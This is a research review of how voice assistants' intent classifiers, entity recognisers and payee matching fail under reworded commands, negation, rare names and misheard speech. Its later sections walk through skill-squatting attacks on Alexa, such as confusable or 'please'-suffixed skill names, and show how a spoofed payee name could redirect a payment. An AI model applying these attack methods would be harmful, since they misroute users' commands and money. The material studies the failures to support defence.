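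### Five tests from 2019 to 2022

Einolghozati and colleagues tested a model for weather and alarm commands with 11 intents and seven slots. The model got the intent and every slot right for 87.1% of ordinary test commands. The team reworded the commands by machine-translating them into Czech or Spanish and back, which turned "pause my current alarm" into "suspend my current alarm". They also generated variations with a network that had learned to reproduce sentences, adding noise to its internal representation of each sentence.

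The model's accuracy on the reworded commands was 29.2%. The team kept only rewordings that changed the predicted intent, which they expected to be rare, so this figure doesn't measure how often rewording defeats the model. People then relabelled the sentences because some of the changes were correct. For example, "cancel the alarm" and "pause the alarm" look like paraphrases but are separate intents. The result does show that the model failed on some ordinary English, such as "When is the sunset", even though it understood "When is dusk".

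Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *NATURE*, avoided that selection in one of their tests by applying one small alteration, chosen at random, to every command in three public data sets. The ten types of alteration included filler words ("like", "you know"), synonyms and words that sound similar. Averaged over the data sets, the better of their two models got 80.6% of the original commands entirely right and 59.0% of the altered ones. It got 28.9% in a harder test that used whichever alteration left another model least sure of the right intent.

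The largest drop on a single data set came from adding closing phrases to the commands in SNIPS, which cover subjects such as music, restaurants and weather. The share of entirely correct results fell from 87.9% to 13.1%. Intent accuracy only fell from 98.3% to 97.7%, so nearly all of the loss was in the slots, presumably because the model took the extra words as part of a playlist or song title. Averaged across the three data sets, adding or removing a final punctuation mark had a larger effect, cutting the share of entirely correct results from 80.6% to 26.6%. The models had apparently learned where in a sentence the slots usually end.

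Some of the lost accuracy came from rewordings that changed a command's meaning but kept its old label. The researchers found synonyms by having a language model fill a gap in the sentence, and its suggestions for "buy" included "sell". Another alteration turned a request to add a tune to a playlist into a request to play it. When 14 volunteers checked a sample, they found the intent label reasonable for 86% to 89% of altered commands, compared with more than 97% of unaltered ones.

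Birshert and Artemova (2021), in *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, attacked multilingual models by mixing languages within a sentence. Their program visits the words in random order, translates each one, and keeps the translation if it increases the model's error, producing sentences such as "what sind die flights from las vegas to ontario". For models trained on all seven languages in the data, intent accuracy fell from 98% to 88%, while the share of sentences with the intent and every slot correct fell from 83% to 14%. A milder version, which took its wording from real translations of the whole sentence, left 35% entirely correct. Birshert and Artemova call the word-by-word figure a rough lower bound because the method ignores context and ambiguity. Real bilingual speakers also don't choose the words most likely to cause errors.

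Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) focused on how speech differs from writing. In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, they altered two collections of conversations about travel and bookings by changing single words, paraphrasing, passing the text through a speech synthesiser and recogniser, and adding hesitations. Across five models, the combined F1 score for intents and slots fell by 6 to 11 points on average. Converting the text to speech and back caused the largest drop, followed by adding hesitations.

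Self-corrections such as "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge" accounted for 5.1 of the 7.4 points that the BERT-based model lost on hesitant speech. "Um" and "uh" caused a small loss, and repeated words caused none. A bank customer who names the wrong payee and then corrects it would produce the same kind of sentence as the Liverpool example.

Le and colleagues looked for failures in the assistant's own traffic by running their classifier on unlabelled user requests and searching for pairs of similar sentences to which it gave different intents. In their example, the classifier labelled "Turn off the TV" as home automation and "Please turn off the TV now" as a Wikipedia request. After the paraphrase detector had filtered the pairs, they trained another model on them to turn sentences the classifier gets right into ones it gets wrong.

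On the German data, this generator changed the classifier's answer in 62% of attempts, or 47% counting only rewordings that passed the paraphrase detector. That beat the four published attacks, none of which exceeded 28%. However, the detector had also selected the generator's training data, which gave the generator an advantage. On SNIPS, the generator's success rate fell from 90% to 12% after the check, well below TextFooler's 66%. The detector could also be lenient. The paper presents changing "rate this textbook a zero" to "give this textbook a three" as a success because both are ratings, although the score is different. A check that ignored the number would be useless for payment commands.

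### What retraining repaired

All five teams then tried to fix their models. Four of them used data augmentation, which adds altered commands to the training data with the right labels. Birshert and Artemova instead trained the underlying language model to fill in missing words in mixed-language sentences, and then taught it intents and slots from ordinary commands. Einolghozati and colleagues also tried penalising the model whenever it treated a command and its altered version differently. Ruan and colleagues, whose classifier had stumbled over "by the first item", applied a penalty of this kind to transcription errors:

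$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y; X) + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid A),\; p(y \mid X)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the correct transcript, $A$ is the recogniser's faulty version, and $y$ is the intent. The first term, cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the correct transcript the wrong intent. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's intent probabilities differ between the two transcripts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. With $\lambda$ at 40, the classifier's score on Alexa data improved by 4.4% on faulty transcripts and 0.9% on correct ones. Plain augmentation improved the score by 1.8% on faulty transcripts and did not improve it on correct ones. Training on faulty transcripts alone lowered the score on correct ones by 3.8%.

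Ruan and colleagues also proposed that such repairs count as making a model more robust only if the model does better on the faulty input and no worse on the clean input. The table compares the five tests by that rule.

| Study | What the score measures | Ordinary commands, before and after retraining | Altered commands, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einolghozati and colleagues | intent and all slots right | 87.1% → 83.6% | 29.2% → 41.3% |
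| Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, hard version | intent and all slots right | 80.6% → 78.3% | 28.9% → 40.6% |
| Birshert and Artemova, word by word | intent and all slots right | 83%, almost unchanged | 14% → about 16% |
| Le and colleagues, German data | intent right | above 90%, then about 1 point lower | 15% → about 85% |
| Liu and colleagues, BERT-based model | F1 for intents and slots | 93.4 → 93.3 | 87.0 → 91.1 |

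Only the defenses in the last two rows come close to a full repair, and most of the others lose accuracy on ordinary commands. A loss of 2 or 3 points is serious for an assistant, because ordinary commands are nearly all of what it receives. Augmentation alone gave Einolghozati and colleagues most of their gain, reaching 40.3% on the altered commands and losing only 0.7 points on the ordinary ones.

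Le and colleagues measured the most impressive recovery, but the same generator produced both their extra training sentences and their test sentences. On MASSIVE, a public collection of assistant commands, the same procedure gained only 25 points. Other studies show more directly that retraining helps most against the kinds of alteration included in the training data. When Einolghozati and colleagues added sentences translated into Spanish and back, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 41.5% on test sentences made the same way, but only from 32.8% to 37.5% on those from the disturbed network. When Liu and colleagues left hesitant speech out of their extra training data, the BERT-based model's score on hesitant speech fell from 92.7 to 85.2, about the same as its score with no extra training.

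Requests that people speak in their own words are a harder test than artificial alterations. Liu and colleagues had people speak 240 such requests and ran the recordings through a speech recogniser. The BERT-based model scored 65.2 on them, compared with 93.4 on the original test set. Retraining raised the score to 69.1, about the same gain as on the artificial alterations, but this closed only a small part of a much bigger gap. When the researchers sorted the model's errors by cause, they found that retraining had cut those from speech characteristics from 14 to 11, but those from varied phrasing, the largest group, only from 21 to 20.

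### Nearly the same words, a different request

Reordering words can matter as much as replacing them. "Move forty pounds from savings to current" and "move forty pounds from current to savings" contain the same words, so a classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words can't distinguish them.

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested how much BERT-type classifiers rely on word order. They used GLUE, a set of general language tests, such as deciding whether two questions are duplicates, on which these models had outscored people. They took only examples that a model had answered correctly, split equally between two possible answers, and randomly shuffled the words of one sentence in each. A model that could no longer make sense of the sentence should have dropped to about 50% accuracy. In five of the six yes-or-no tasks, however, 75% to 90% of answers stayed the same,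 and the models' confidence fell by only about 2%. Swapping two nouns, which often changes the meaning but keeps the grammar intact, left 86% to 98% of answers unchanged.

The sixth task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the models' accuracy fell to about 51% on shuffled sentences. So these models could use word order when their training rewarded it, but training on the other tasks mostly didn't.

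Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tried to reorder the words of ordinary English sentences so that they would mean something substantially different, and rarely succeeded. Ignoring word order is therefore usually harmless, and a test made of typical sentences will seldom catch a model doing it. But an attacker can deliberately choose an exception, such as a command to transfer money between two accounts.

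Negation is a more common problem for commands, and here there is a direct measurement on intents. Many chatbots use an encoder, a model that turns each utterance into a list of numbers, and assign a new utterance to the intent whose examples lie closest. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, a study mostly by Amazon researchers, tested this with sets of three utterances. An example is "I want to order a pizza" ($u$), another sentence with the same intent, "I need pizza" ($u^p$), and the negation "I don't want to order pizza" ($u^n$). The encoder $f$ passes if

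$$D\big(f(u), f(u^p)\big) < D\big(f(u), f(u^n)\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two lists of numbers (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them). In other words, the two people who want pizza should be closer together than the person who wants it and the person who doesn't.

Four encoders passed between 19% and 24% of the time. Random guessing would pass half the time, so the shared words were misleading the encoders. When the same-intent sentence was only a hint, such as "I am really hungry", they passed 2% to 4% of the time. Extra training on sentences written by a language model raised one encoder's score from 23% to 51%, and from 3% to 20% when the same-intent sentence was a hint.

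The test is harsh because the negated sentence differs from the original by only a word or two, which favors it in any measure of similarity. In a sample of 59 negations, human judges thought nine still expressed the original intent. When the researchers gave the encoders a choice between an intent and its explicit opposite, the encoders matched 78% to 87% of the negated utterances to the correct one. They did register the "don't", but a normal list of intents has no intent for the negated command. If a smart lock's list has an intent for unlocking the door and none for leaving it alone, the assistant will probably classify "don't unlock the door" as a request to unlock it.

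Models may handle negation badly partly because their training data contains few examples of it. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) counted negations in data sets used to test language understanding. In all but one, between 0.8% and 16% of sentences contained a negation, compared with 23% to 30% in general English. A model that ignored every "not" would therefore lose few marks on such tests.

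Developers have worked around the problem in two ways. *Converse* (2022), a system for building assistants, runs a separate negation detector and combines its result with the intent model's. Rezaei and Blanco (2024), in *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, had models work with a version of the sentence without negation, which improved results on a question-answering dataset built around negation and on five other tasks. For the smart lock, that would mean rewriting "don't unlock the door" as "keep the door locked" before any other processing.

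### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Tolerance of clumsy or incomplete input has probably improved most, though the comparison is indirect because the newer studies use other tasks. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested language models on programming problems. The models' code still passed 85% of the time when the problem descriptions were heavily damaged. But when a small edit reversed a requirement, such as asking for the minimum instead of the maximum, the models adapted their code in only 54% of cases.

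The problems seem to have come from a descriptive function name, which the models used to guess the task. Hiding the name made them more likely to follow the edit but less able to handle missing detail. A word like "transfer" in a spoken command may have the same effect, helping the model understand a mumbled sentence but also causing it to miss a "don't".

The recent test closest to intent classification is *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026). The models had to turn a plain-language request from someone who runs a computing service into a service-level objective, a measurable target that software can enforce, and reject invalid requests. The researchers gave 716 requests and 2,148 reworded versions to small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, in 16 combinations of model and prompt. Rewording lowered the F1 score on valid requests in 14 of the 16 combinations, by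 up to 9.4 points.

The effect on invalid requests was worse. The models became less likely to reject them in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 18.8 points, and prompts without worked examples were the most fragile. Phrasing a broken fragment like a normal request made it look acceptable. A voice assistant relies on its fallback intent to reject such requests, so an attacker might get further by phrasing nonsense politely than by disguising it. The study covers only small models, and larger ones may reject invalid requests more reliably.

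For speech, researchers have begun to replace tests of intents and slots with tests of tool calls. *Spoken Function Calling* (2026) covers 300 everyday tools and holds out 68 of them to test whether a model can handle tools it wasn't trained on. *Audio2Tool* (2026) divides its spoken requests into eight levels, from choosing the right tool to filling in its arguments and combining several steps. Its rationale is that existing leaderboards do little to show which of these went wrong. That distinction would have been useful in the older benchmarks too, where a model could keep nearly all its intent accuracy while getting far fewer commands entirely right.

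Language models have improved less at handling negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". This changed the right answer, but the models changed theirs in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. Their new answers were nearly always of a suitable type, so they weren't answering at random. The paper tested questions, not commands, and a model might pay more attention to "don't" in a command.

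Experiments with robots suggest that negating a command might not change what the model understands. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Asked for any tool except the knife, a robot running such a model may hand over the knife. One leading model, π0.5, succeeded in 12.4% of real-world trials with negated instructions. The researchers then added small extra layers and trained only those, pairing each negated instruction with ordinary ones that satisfied it. Success rose to 88.8% without harming performance on ordinary instructions. However, they designed the method for a given set of negated instructions, so the result is closer to the retraining successes of 2022 than to a general understanding of "don't".

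## How can an entity recogniser be led to the wrong person, device or amount?

An assistant can correctly classify "transfer forty pounds to Alice" as a transfer and still send the wrong sum or pay the wrong person. A confidence threshold on the intent does not prevent this, because the intent is right and its score is high. The table shows three ways the rest of the command can go wrong.

| What goes wrong | What the user says | What the software does |
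|---|---|---|
| The recogniser marks the wrong words | "transfer a hundred and forty pounds to Alice" | marks only "forty pounds" and sends £40 |
| The recogniser gives the right words the wrong type | "transfer forty pounds to Chase" | takes a friend called Chase for the American bank |
| Entity resolution picks the wrong record | "transfer forty pounds to Alice" | pays a different Alice |

### Marking the wrong words

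In a boundary error, the marked phrase starts or stops in the wrong place. In the first row, the recogniser tags "a hundred and" as O and starts the amount at "forty". Forty pounds is a valid amount, so nothing about it would trigger an error in a later step. Device names can cause the same problem. If a house has lamps called "bedroom" and "bedroom two", and the recogniser marks only "bedroom" in "dim bedroom two", the assistant will dim the wrong lamp.

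Boundary errors are most dangerous when the wrong phrase is also valid. If the recogniser marks "Alice please" as the payee and nobody on the list has that name, the assistant will probably ask again.

Small changes in wording can move entity boundaries. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues' model handled "play some sixties music" correctly. When they changed "play" to "plays", the model still marked "sixties" as the year but also marked "plays" as an album. Adding the filler word "like" before "listen to dragon ball: music collection" made the model split a single title into an artist, "dragon ball", and an album, "collection". That one word caused a boundary error, a type error and a misclassified intent.

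### Why recognisers trust the name more than the sentence

A type error puts the right words in the wrong category. The category can determine which list the assistant searches next. If the recogniser labels a friend called Chase as a company, the assistant may search the companies that bill the user and fail to find the friend.

Recognisers make these errors partly because a name is usually a good clue to its type. In most training text, "Madrid" is a place and "Gonzales" is a person, so a model can get nearly every example right by learning which names go with which types. Training changes a model mainly in response to its mistakes, so once the names alone give the right answer, the model learns little about the words around them.

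A simplified calculation shows the effect. If a name $n$ and its context $c$ provide independent clues to the type, then

$$\frac{P(\text{person}\mid n,c)}{P(\text{place}\mid n,c)}=\frac{P(\text{person}\mid n)}{P(\text{place}\mid n)}\times\frac{P(c\mid \text{person})}{P(c\mid \text{place})}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that "Paris" is a place 20 times as often as it is a person, and that people are 50 times as likely as places to appear after "transfer forty pounds to". The odds are then 1/20 × 50, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of a person. A recogniser that has learned to treat the context as favouring a person by only 5 to 1 gets 1/20 × 5, or 4 to 1 in favour of a place. It could still do very well on ordinary test sentences, where the name and the context usually agree.

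Relying on the name itself is often sensible. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, point out that in "James won the league" the name is the only clue that James is a person. They call it "name regularity bias" when a model follows the name even though the sentence contradicts it.

To measure this bias, they collected Wikipedia sentences containing names that belong to more than one thing, such as Obama, which is also a city in Japan. They kept a sentence only if a popular recogniser got the name's type wrong with more than 85% confidence, while a second program, run on the sentence with the name blanked out, got it right by a clear margin. For "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", the second program gave a probability of 0.61 to a place, 0.28 to an organisation and 0.11 to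 a person. After a human check, 5,275 sentences remained. A control set used the same names in easy sentences, such as ones about Obama the president.

Five recognisers scored between 87 and 93 (F1, out of 100) on standard news tests. On the ambiguous names, three older designs scored between 28 and 43, and two built by fine-tuning BERT scored about 75. All five scored at least 92 on the control set, so Wikipedia's style didn't explain the low scores. They identified the names' boundaries correctly more than 99% of the time, so when they failed, they had nearly always assigned the wrong type.

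These scores don't measure how often recognisers fail on ordinary names, because the team selected sentences that had already fooled a recogniser. They do show that a recogniser can follow the name even when the rest of the sentence clearly points to a different answer. A larger version of BERT did no better, and neither did models trained on four times as much data. BERT's advantage over the older designs seems to come from its original training, when it learned to guess hidden words from their surroundings. When the team replaced nearly all of its pretrained weights with random ones, its score fell to the level of the older models.

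The team's remedies, based on the same idea, were to hide some names during training, freeze the lower half of BERT to preserve what it had learned about context, and add learned noise to make the names less informative. Together these changes raised the larger BERT model's score on ambiguous names from 75.6 to 89.7, with no loss on the standard test.

### Rare names and misspelled names

Two other teams changed existing sentences instead of searching for difficult ones. In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) replaced the names in a standard test set with rarer real names of the same kind, for example changing Beijing to the Italian city of Bari. They made replacement names for people by combining random first, middle and last names. Separately, they used BERT to replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs around the names with plausible but unlikely words.

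Simoncini and Spanakis (2021), in *SeqAttack*, ran automated attacks on a BERT recogniser, using 256 news sentences that it handled well. They ran DeepWordBug, the misspelling program that Le and colleagues used against intent classifiers, once allowing it to misspell names and once not. Other attacks replaced or inserted words but left the names alone.

| Test | What changed | F1 before | F1 after |
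|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaddar and colleagues, larger BERT | ambiguous names, used in a sense the name doesn't suggest | 92.9 | 75.6 |
| Lin and colleagues, best of six models | names replaced with rarer ones | 92.4 | 63.4 |
| Lin and colleagues, best of six models | words around the names replaced | 92.4 | 87.2 |
| Lin and colleagues, best of six models | both | 92.4 | 58.5 |
| Simoncini and Spanakis | misspellings anywhere, including names | 98 | 49 |
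| Simoncini and Spanakis | misspellings outside names only | 98 | 89 |
| Simoncini and Spanakis | words around the names replaced | 98 | 79 |

In both studies, changing the names hurt the recognisers' performance much more than changing the words around them, so the recognisers did not rely mostly on context. When both were changed, Lin and colleagues' best model gave the wrong type to 14.3% of names, up from 4.5%, and missed 10.8% completely, up from 7.1%.

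The context still matters. In one sentence, changing "standings" to "ranking" made Simoncini and Spanakis's recogniser stop marking "Super G", a ski race, as a name. Lin and colleagues found almost no overlap between the names that failed when they changed the name itself and those that failed when they changed its context.

The scores in both studies are closer to a worst case than to a typical one, because Lin and colleagues kept replacement names that the recognisers got wrong when given the name alone, and the misspelling program tried changes until one succeeded or time ran out. Some altered sentences may also have changed in meaning, a criticism that Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues make of earlier attack methods in *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*. It applies most obviously to misspelled names, because a name with a different letter may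 belong to somebody else.

Retraining helped with misspellings. Simoncini and Spanakis trained a recogniser on a third of the usual data, and it scored 51 under attack. Adding 2,000 misspelled examples raised this to 79, while the score on ordinary text stayed at about 90. Retraining helped less with rare names. Lin and colleagues tried three methods, the best of which replaced the letters of names in the training data with random ones so that the model had to rely on the surrounding words. This raised the score on rare names only from 63.4 to 66.3.

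### What carries over from writing to speech

All three tests used written text, with capital letters and punctuation. Capitals are a strong clue to names in English. *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition Models Under Adversarial Attack* (Das and Paik, 2022) reports that removing capitals from five collections of text sharply lowered the scores of all the recognisers that relied on them. Transcripts of voice commands often have no capitals or punctuation. A recogniser trained on such transcripts can't depend on capitals, but it loses a clue that separates a friend called Will from the verb "will".

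Misspellings don't carry over directly to voice assistants because a typo can't be spoken. However, speech recognition can turn an unfamiliar name into a familiar one that sounds similar, which has much the same effect. When Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues swapped one word per command for a similar-sounding one, such as "which" for "watch", the share of commands that their better model got entirely right fell from 80.6% to 58.5%.

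The same study also found evidence that commands are easier than news in one respect. When the researchers swapped first names, places and numbers for others of the same type, the share of commands handled entirely correctly fell by only about two points. Commands follow a few patterns, and the phrase after "transfer forty pounds to" is almost always a payee. The study did not pick names for their rarity, so it provides little evidence of how a recogniser would treat the unusual names in Lin and colleagues' test.

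*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested a speech recogniser that the researchers had trained to tag named entities as it transcribed spoken Wikipedia articles. It did well on dates and nationalities but poorly on places, products and works of art. It did reasonably well on people's names, which the researchers attribute to Wikipedia's emphasis on celebrities, so it may do worse on the names of ordinary payees.

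### Resolving the right words to the wrong record

Even if the recogniser correctly marks "Alice" as the payee, the software still has to find her in a list. Suppose the user's friend Alice is listed as Alicia Martin, the name on her bank account. The list also contains Alice Morton, a decorator the user has paid a couple of times.

A simple way to compare names is to count the letters that one must insert, delete or change to turn one into the other. This number is called the edit distance, $d$. Dividing it by the length of the longer name gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

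$$s(a,b)=1-\frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

Turning "Alice" into "Alicia" takes two edits (change the "e" to an "i" and add an "a"), so the similarity is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The decorator's first name matches exactly and scores 1, so if only names are compared, the decorator gets the forty pounds.

A better system would also consider whom the user normally pays. In this illustration, the similarity of the first names counts for 70% of the total score and the payee's share of past payments for 30%. The weights and payment shares are invented. Real systems may also compare how names sound.

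| Saved payee | Name similarity | Share of past payments | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alicia Martin, the friend | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Alice Morton, the decorator | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

The friend now scores slightly higher than the decorator. If the decorator does some more work and the shares become 0.85 and 0.10, the friend scores 0.72 and the decorator 0.73. If the developer's code always takes the first match, a user who says the same sentence as last month will pay the decorator instead of the friend. The transcript, the intent and the tags are all correct, so only a comparison of the top two scores would reveal the problem.

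An attacker who can choose a name on the list can exploit this by appearing as plain "Alice", which would match the command exactly. Bank customers usually name their own payees, which makes this harder, but strangers may control the names in a shared address book or an app where people choose their own display names. Skill squatting exploits the same kind of matching on skill names. Mistaken matches can also happen without an attacker. In 2018 an Echo matched background conversation to a name in its owners' contacts and sent that person a recording.

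### Songs with the right titles

Outsiders also supply the names in music catalogues. According to Amazon's *Understand Voice Modeling*, a guide for developers of music skills, Alexa already recognises popular artists and albums, and Amazon begins adding the less familiar names and titles within two weeks of a music service uploading its catalogue.

Small children often ask smart speakers for songs about poop, and several musicians have earned money from songs with matching titles. In a national radio item transcribed in Central Florida Public Media's *When kids yell 'Alexa, play poop,' you'll hear these songs* (2022), BuzzFeed reporter Katie Notopoulos said that 90% of these musicians' plays came from Amazon Music, Alexa's default music player. One of the musicians, Matt Farley, has recorded more than 23,000 songs. Notopoulos explains in *Songwriter's Corner* that many of his songs include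 phrases and names that someone might search for. Farley told her that Amazon provided at least 30% of his income, and Futurism's *Poop Music* quotes him as saying, "It's gotta be from Alexa."

The link to voice requests is likely but unproven. Amazon didn't answer Notopoulos's questions, and Spotify told her it couldn't determine how listeners had started the songs. It is also unclear how far the musicians planned for voice requests. Farley wrote titles to match searches of any kind, and another musician, Joey Helpish, took the title of his most profitable song from a four-year-old who shouted it during a songwriting session. Record companies, however, were exploring ways to tag songs so that voice systems would return them more often, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Hits Daily Double's *ALEXA IS MUSIC APP*.

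When a request doesn't name a particular song, the assistant plays whichever one its supplier has given the closest title. Nobody was deceived in these cases, since the children presumably got what they wanted. But an attacker could use the same method on a list where a match has more serious consequences for the user than a few minutes of music.

### Language models and spoken names

Large language models were trained on many more names than the recognisers of 2021, and the best ones are nearly free of the bias towards familiar names in written text. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, resembles the mineral adamite. The names appeared in short texts that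 could be about either a person or a thing, and the models had to find the personal information.

GPT-5 recognised 97% of popular American first names but 72% of the lookalike names, and only 12% of those that resembled minerals. Flair, an older recogniser that isn't a large language model, found 83% of the lookalikes, more than nine of the 12 language models did. Volunteers recognised about two-thirds of a selection of lookalikes that the models often got wrong, compared with 97% of ordinary names.

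In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that two newer models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, recognised 92% to 93% of the lookalikes. Adding one example of an unusual name and a warning to the prompt raised an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 78% to 95%. The test texts were deliberately ambiguous, whereas a payment command makes it much clearer that the name belongs to a person or a company.

Spoken names are still a serious problem. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) tested voice agents built on current models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In each of 200 tasks, the agent had to ask a simulated caller for a missing detail, such as a name, an address or a code, and store it exactly. The caller spelled words accurately when asked and corrected the agent's mistakes. An agent that received the same conversations as text passed every task, but the four voice configurations succeeded on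 14% to 41% of tasks in all three conditions (normal, noisy and full of interruptions).

Pooled over the four configurations, the agents passed all three conditions for 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers, but only 30% of people's names, 10% of addresses and 3% of invented names. Unlike names, dates and phone numbers have a fixed format that rules out many errors.

The agents tended to check difficult names more often, but only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked ended up correct. Some agents repeated the error, and others made up a new value. Stricter instructions on when to ask for a spelling and read the answer back raised the success rate to between 37% and 54% and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call.

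*EVA-Bench* (2026), a separate test of voice agents, also suggests that transcribing names and codes is the bottleneck. Among systems that transcribe speech before passing it to a language model, those that transcribed these details more accurately also completed more tasks (correlation 0.93). This doesn't prove that transcription errors caused the failures, since better systems may be better at both.

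An assistant making a payment has an advantage over Ray and Barres's agents because the payee is usually on a short list, so it can match a misheard "Alis" to "Alice". But the list can also hide a mistake. Without one, a misheard name ends up as a misspelling that someone may notice, whereas a system that always picks the closest match replaces it with the name of a real payee. Reading the command back only helps if the assistant says the full name on the record, since "forty pounds to Alice" would sound right to the user even if the money was about to go to a different Alice.

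## How can outsiders change what a command is matched to?

Any developer can change which skill a command reaches by adding a name to the store of skills that Alexa searches for every user. Bank customers, by contrast, mostly choose their own payees. Adding a name takes only a developer account, and researchers have tried it in a live skill store. An outsider can also try to alter the examples a model learns from, but that requires access to the training data.

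### Where a stranger's words enter the match

Suppose the user says "Alexa, ask True Bank to transfer forty pounds to Alice". Alexa first has to work out which skill "True Bank" means, and it considers skill names from every developer in the store. Each skill's intents are separate, so a rival developer can't add a phrase to the bank's list. But if Alexa matches the name to the rival's skill, it uses that skill's intents and slots to interpret the rest of the sentence.

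Zhang, Xu and colleagues give the example of a bank that publishes "The True Bank Skill". An attacker publishes "The Truth Bank Skill", which adds a branch for "truth" beside the one for "true" in the classification tree. A user who mistakenly says "install The Truth Bank Skill" gets the attacker's version, with little or no sign that anything went wrong.

Two of Amazon's design choices made this easier. Until April 2017, people had to enable a skill before using it, much as they would install an app. Amazon then dropped that step, as Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) note in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*. According to *SkillFence* (2022), Alexa enables a skill automatically when the user invokes it, so users could choose a skill just by saying its name. Amazon also let several skills share a name. In late 2017, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Mitigating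 the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, counted 66 Alexa skills with the invocation name "cat facts". Alexa chose among them by an unpublished rule. Google did not allow duplicate names.

### Names that sound alike

An attacker who squats on a name has to register the misheard version in advance, so the attack works best on mistakes that speech recognition makes repeatedly. To find such mistakes, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues took 11,460 recordings of 60 American speakers saying 188 single words and sent each recording to Alexa 50 times. Alexa transcribed the right word 68.9% of the time. For most words the errors had no pattern, but for 24 words Alexa was wrong more than half the time and usually produced the same wrong word. Eight of these 24 errors were homophones, such as "sale" for "sail", and ten differed from the spoken word by a single sound, such as "lock"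 for "luck".

The researchers then built 27 pairs of test skills, such as "Coal" and "Call", and measured how often a request for the first skill opened the second. They chose the pairs using half of the speakers and tested them on the other half. Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs. In 18 of those pairs, it did so for more than half of the requests, including every request for "Coal". In the other seven, it did so for between 3% and 27% of requests.

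Alexa never misrouted requests in two of the pairs. A request for "Loud" did not open "Louder" because Alexa took "louder" as a command to raise the volume. A request for "Boil" did not open "Boyle", although Alexa had transcribed "boil" as "Boyle" about 94% of the time in the earlier test. The researchers had no explanation for this. A predictable transcription error does not always become a routing error, so an attacker would have to test each name.

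Some errors mostly affect one group of speakers, so an attacker could target that group. A skill called "Rap" received 98% of women's requests for "Rip", compared with 67% of requests from all speakers. Ten of the 12 such pairs aimed at one gender worked significantly better on the intended group, as did 8 of the 11 aimed at one region. The regional results are less certain because each region had only ten speakers.

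Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues at Illinois used one-word names and worked only in a private developer environment. They also used Alexa's errors to predict which skills already in the store had confusable names. If Alexa confuses "luck" with "lock", for example, it may also confuse "duck" with "dock". These predictions were right for a little over a quarter of the words they hadn't tested before. The method found 381 pairs of skills in the store with confusable names. A user of Phish Geek, a skill about the rock band Phish, complained in a review that it told them things like "Some fish have fangs!", presumably because Alexa had opened Fish Geek. The researchers found no clear evidence that any developer had chosen a confusable name on purpose.

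### Names that fit the way people talk

An attacker can also exploit a name that Alexa transcribes perfectly. Zhang, Mi and colleagues found that both Alexa and Google Assistant looked for the longest skill name that matched the command, so "tell me funny cat facts" opened a skill called "funny cat facts" instead of "cat facts". An attacker could publish a skill called "Capital One Please" and receive customers of the bank Capital One who added "please" to their request. In a survey of 156 owners of smart speakers, 64% of those with an Amazon Echo said they would use a phrase like "open Sleep Sounds please", and 28% of all respondents had opened a skill they didn't intend to.

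The researchers tested this with ten existing skills on each platform, creating rival skills by adding "please", "my", "the" or "app" to each name. Alexa opened the rival skill in 37 of 40 cases. Google Assistant did so in 10 of 40 cases, all with "app", apparently because Google filtered out the other words. Misspelling "please" and "my" as "plese" and "mai" got around the filter, and the rival skill opened all 20 times.

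They also repeated the test of similar sounds on the names of real skills. Out of 100 Alexa skills chosen at random, Alexa never recognised the names of 17 when a given synthetic voice spoke them. The researchers named rival skills after Alexa's wrong transcripts, and Alexa opened these rivals for 10 of the 17 with one voice and 12 with the other.

The team ran these trials in the platforms' test modes, but also published four imitators of Sleep and Relaxation Sounds in the public Alexa store. That skill had the most reviews of any on Alexa, and users open it by saying "sleep sounds". All four imitators played sleep sounds, but they had a smaller choice of sounds and a different welcome message. For comparison, the team added a fifth skill whose name would not be confused with the original's, and collected three weeks of usage data.

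| Name that opens the skill | Users | Requests the skill couldn't serve, per user | Sessions that users quit at once, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleep sounds please | 325 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| soothing sleep sounds | 294 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| the sleep sounds | 144 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| sleep sounds | 109 | 1.59 | 0.51 |
| incredible fast sleep (comparison) | 200 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

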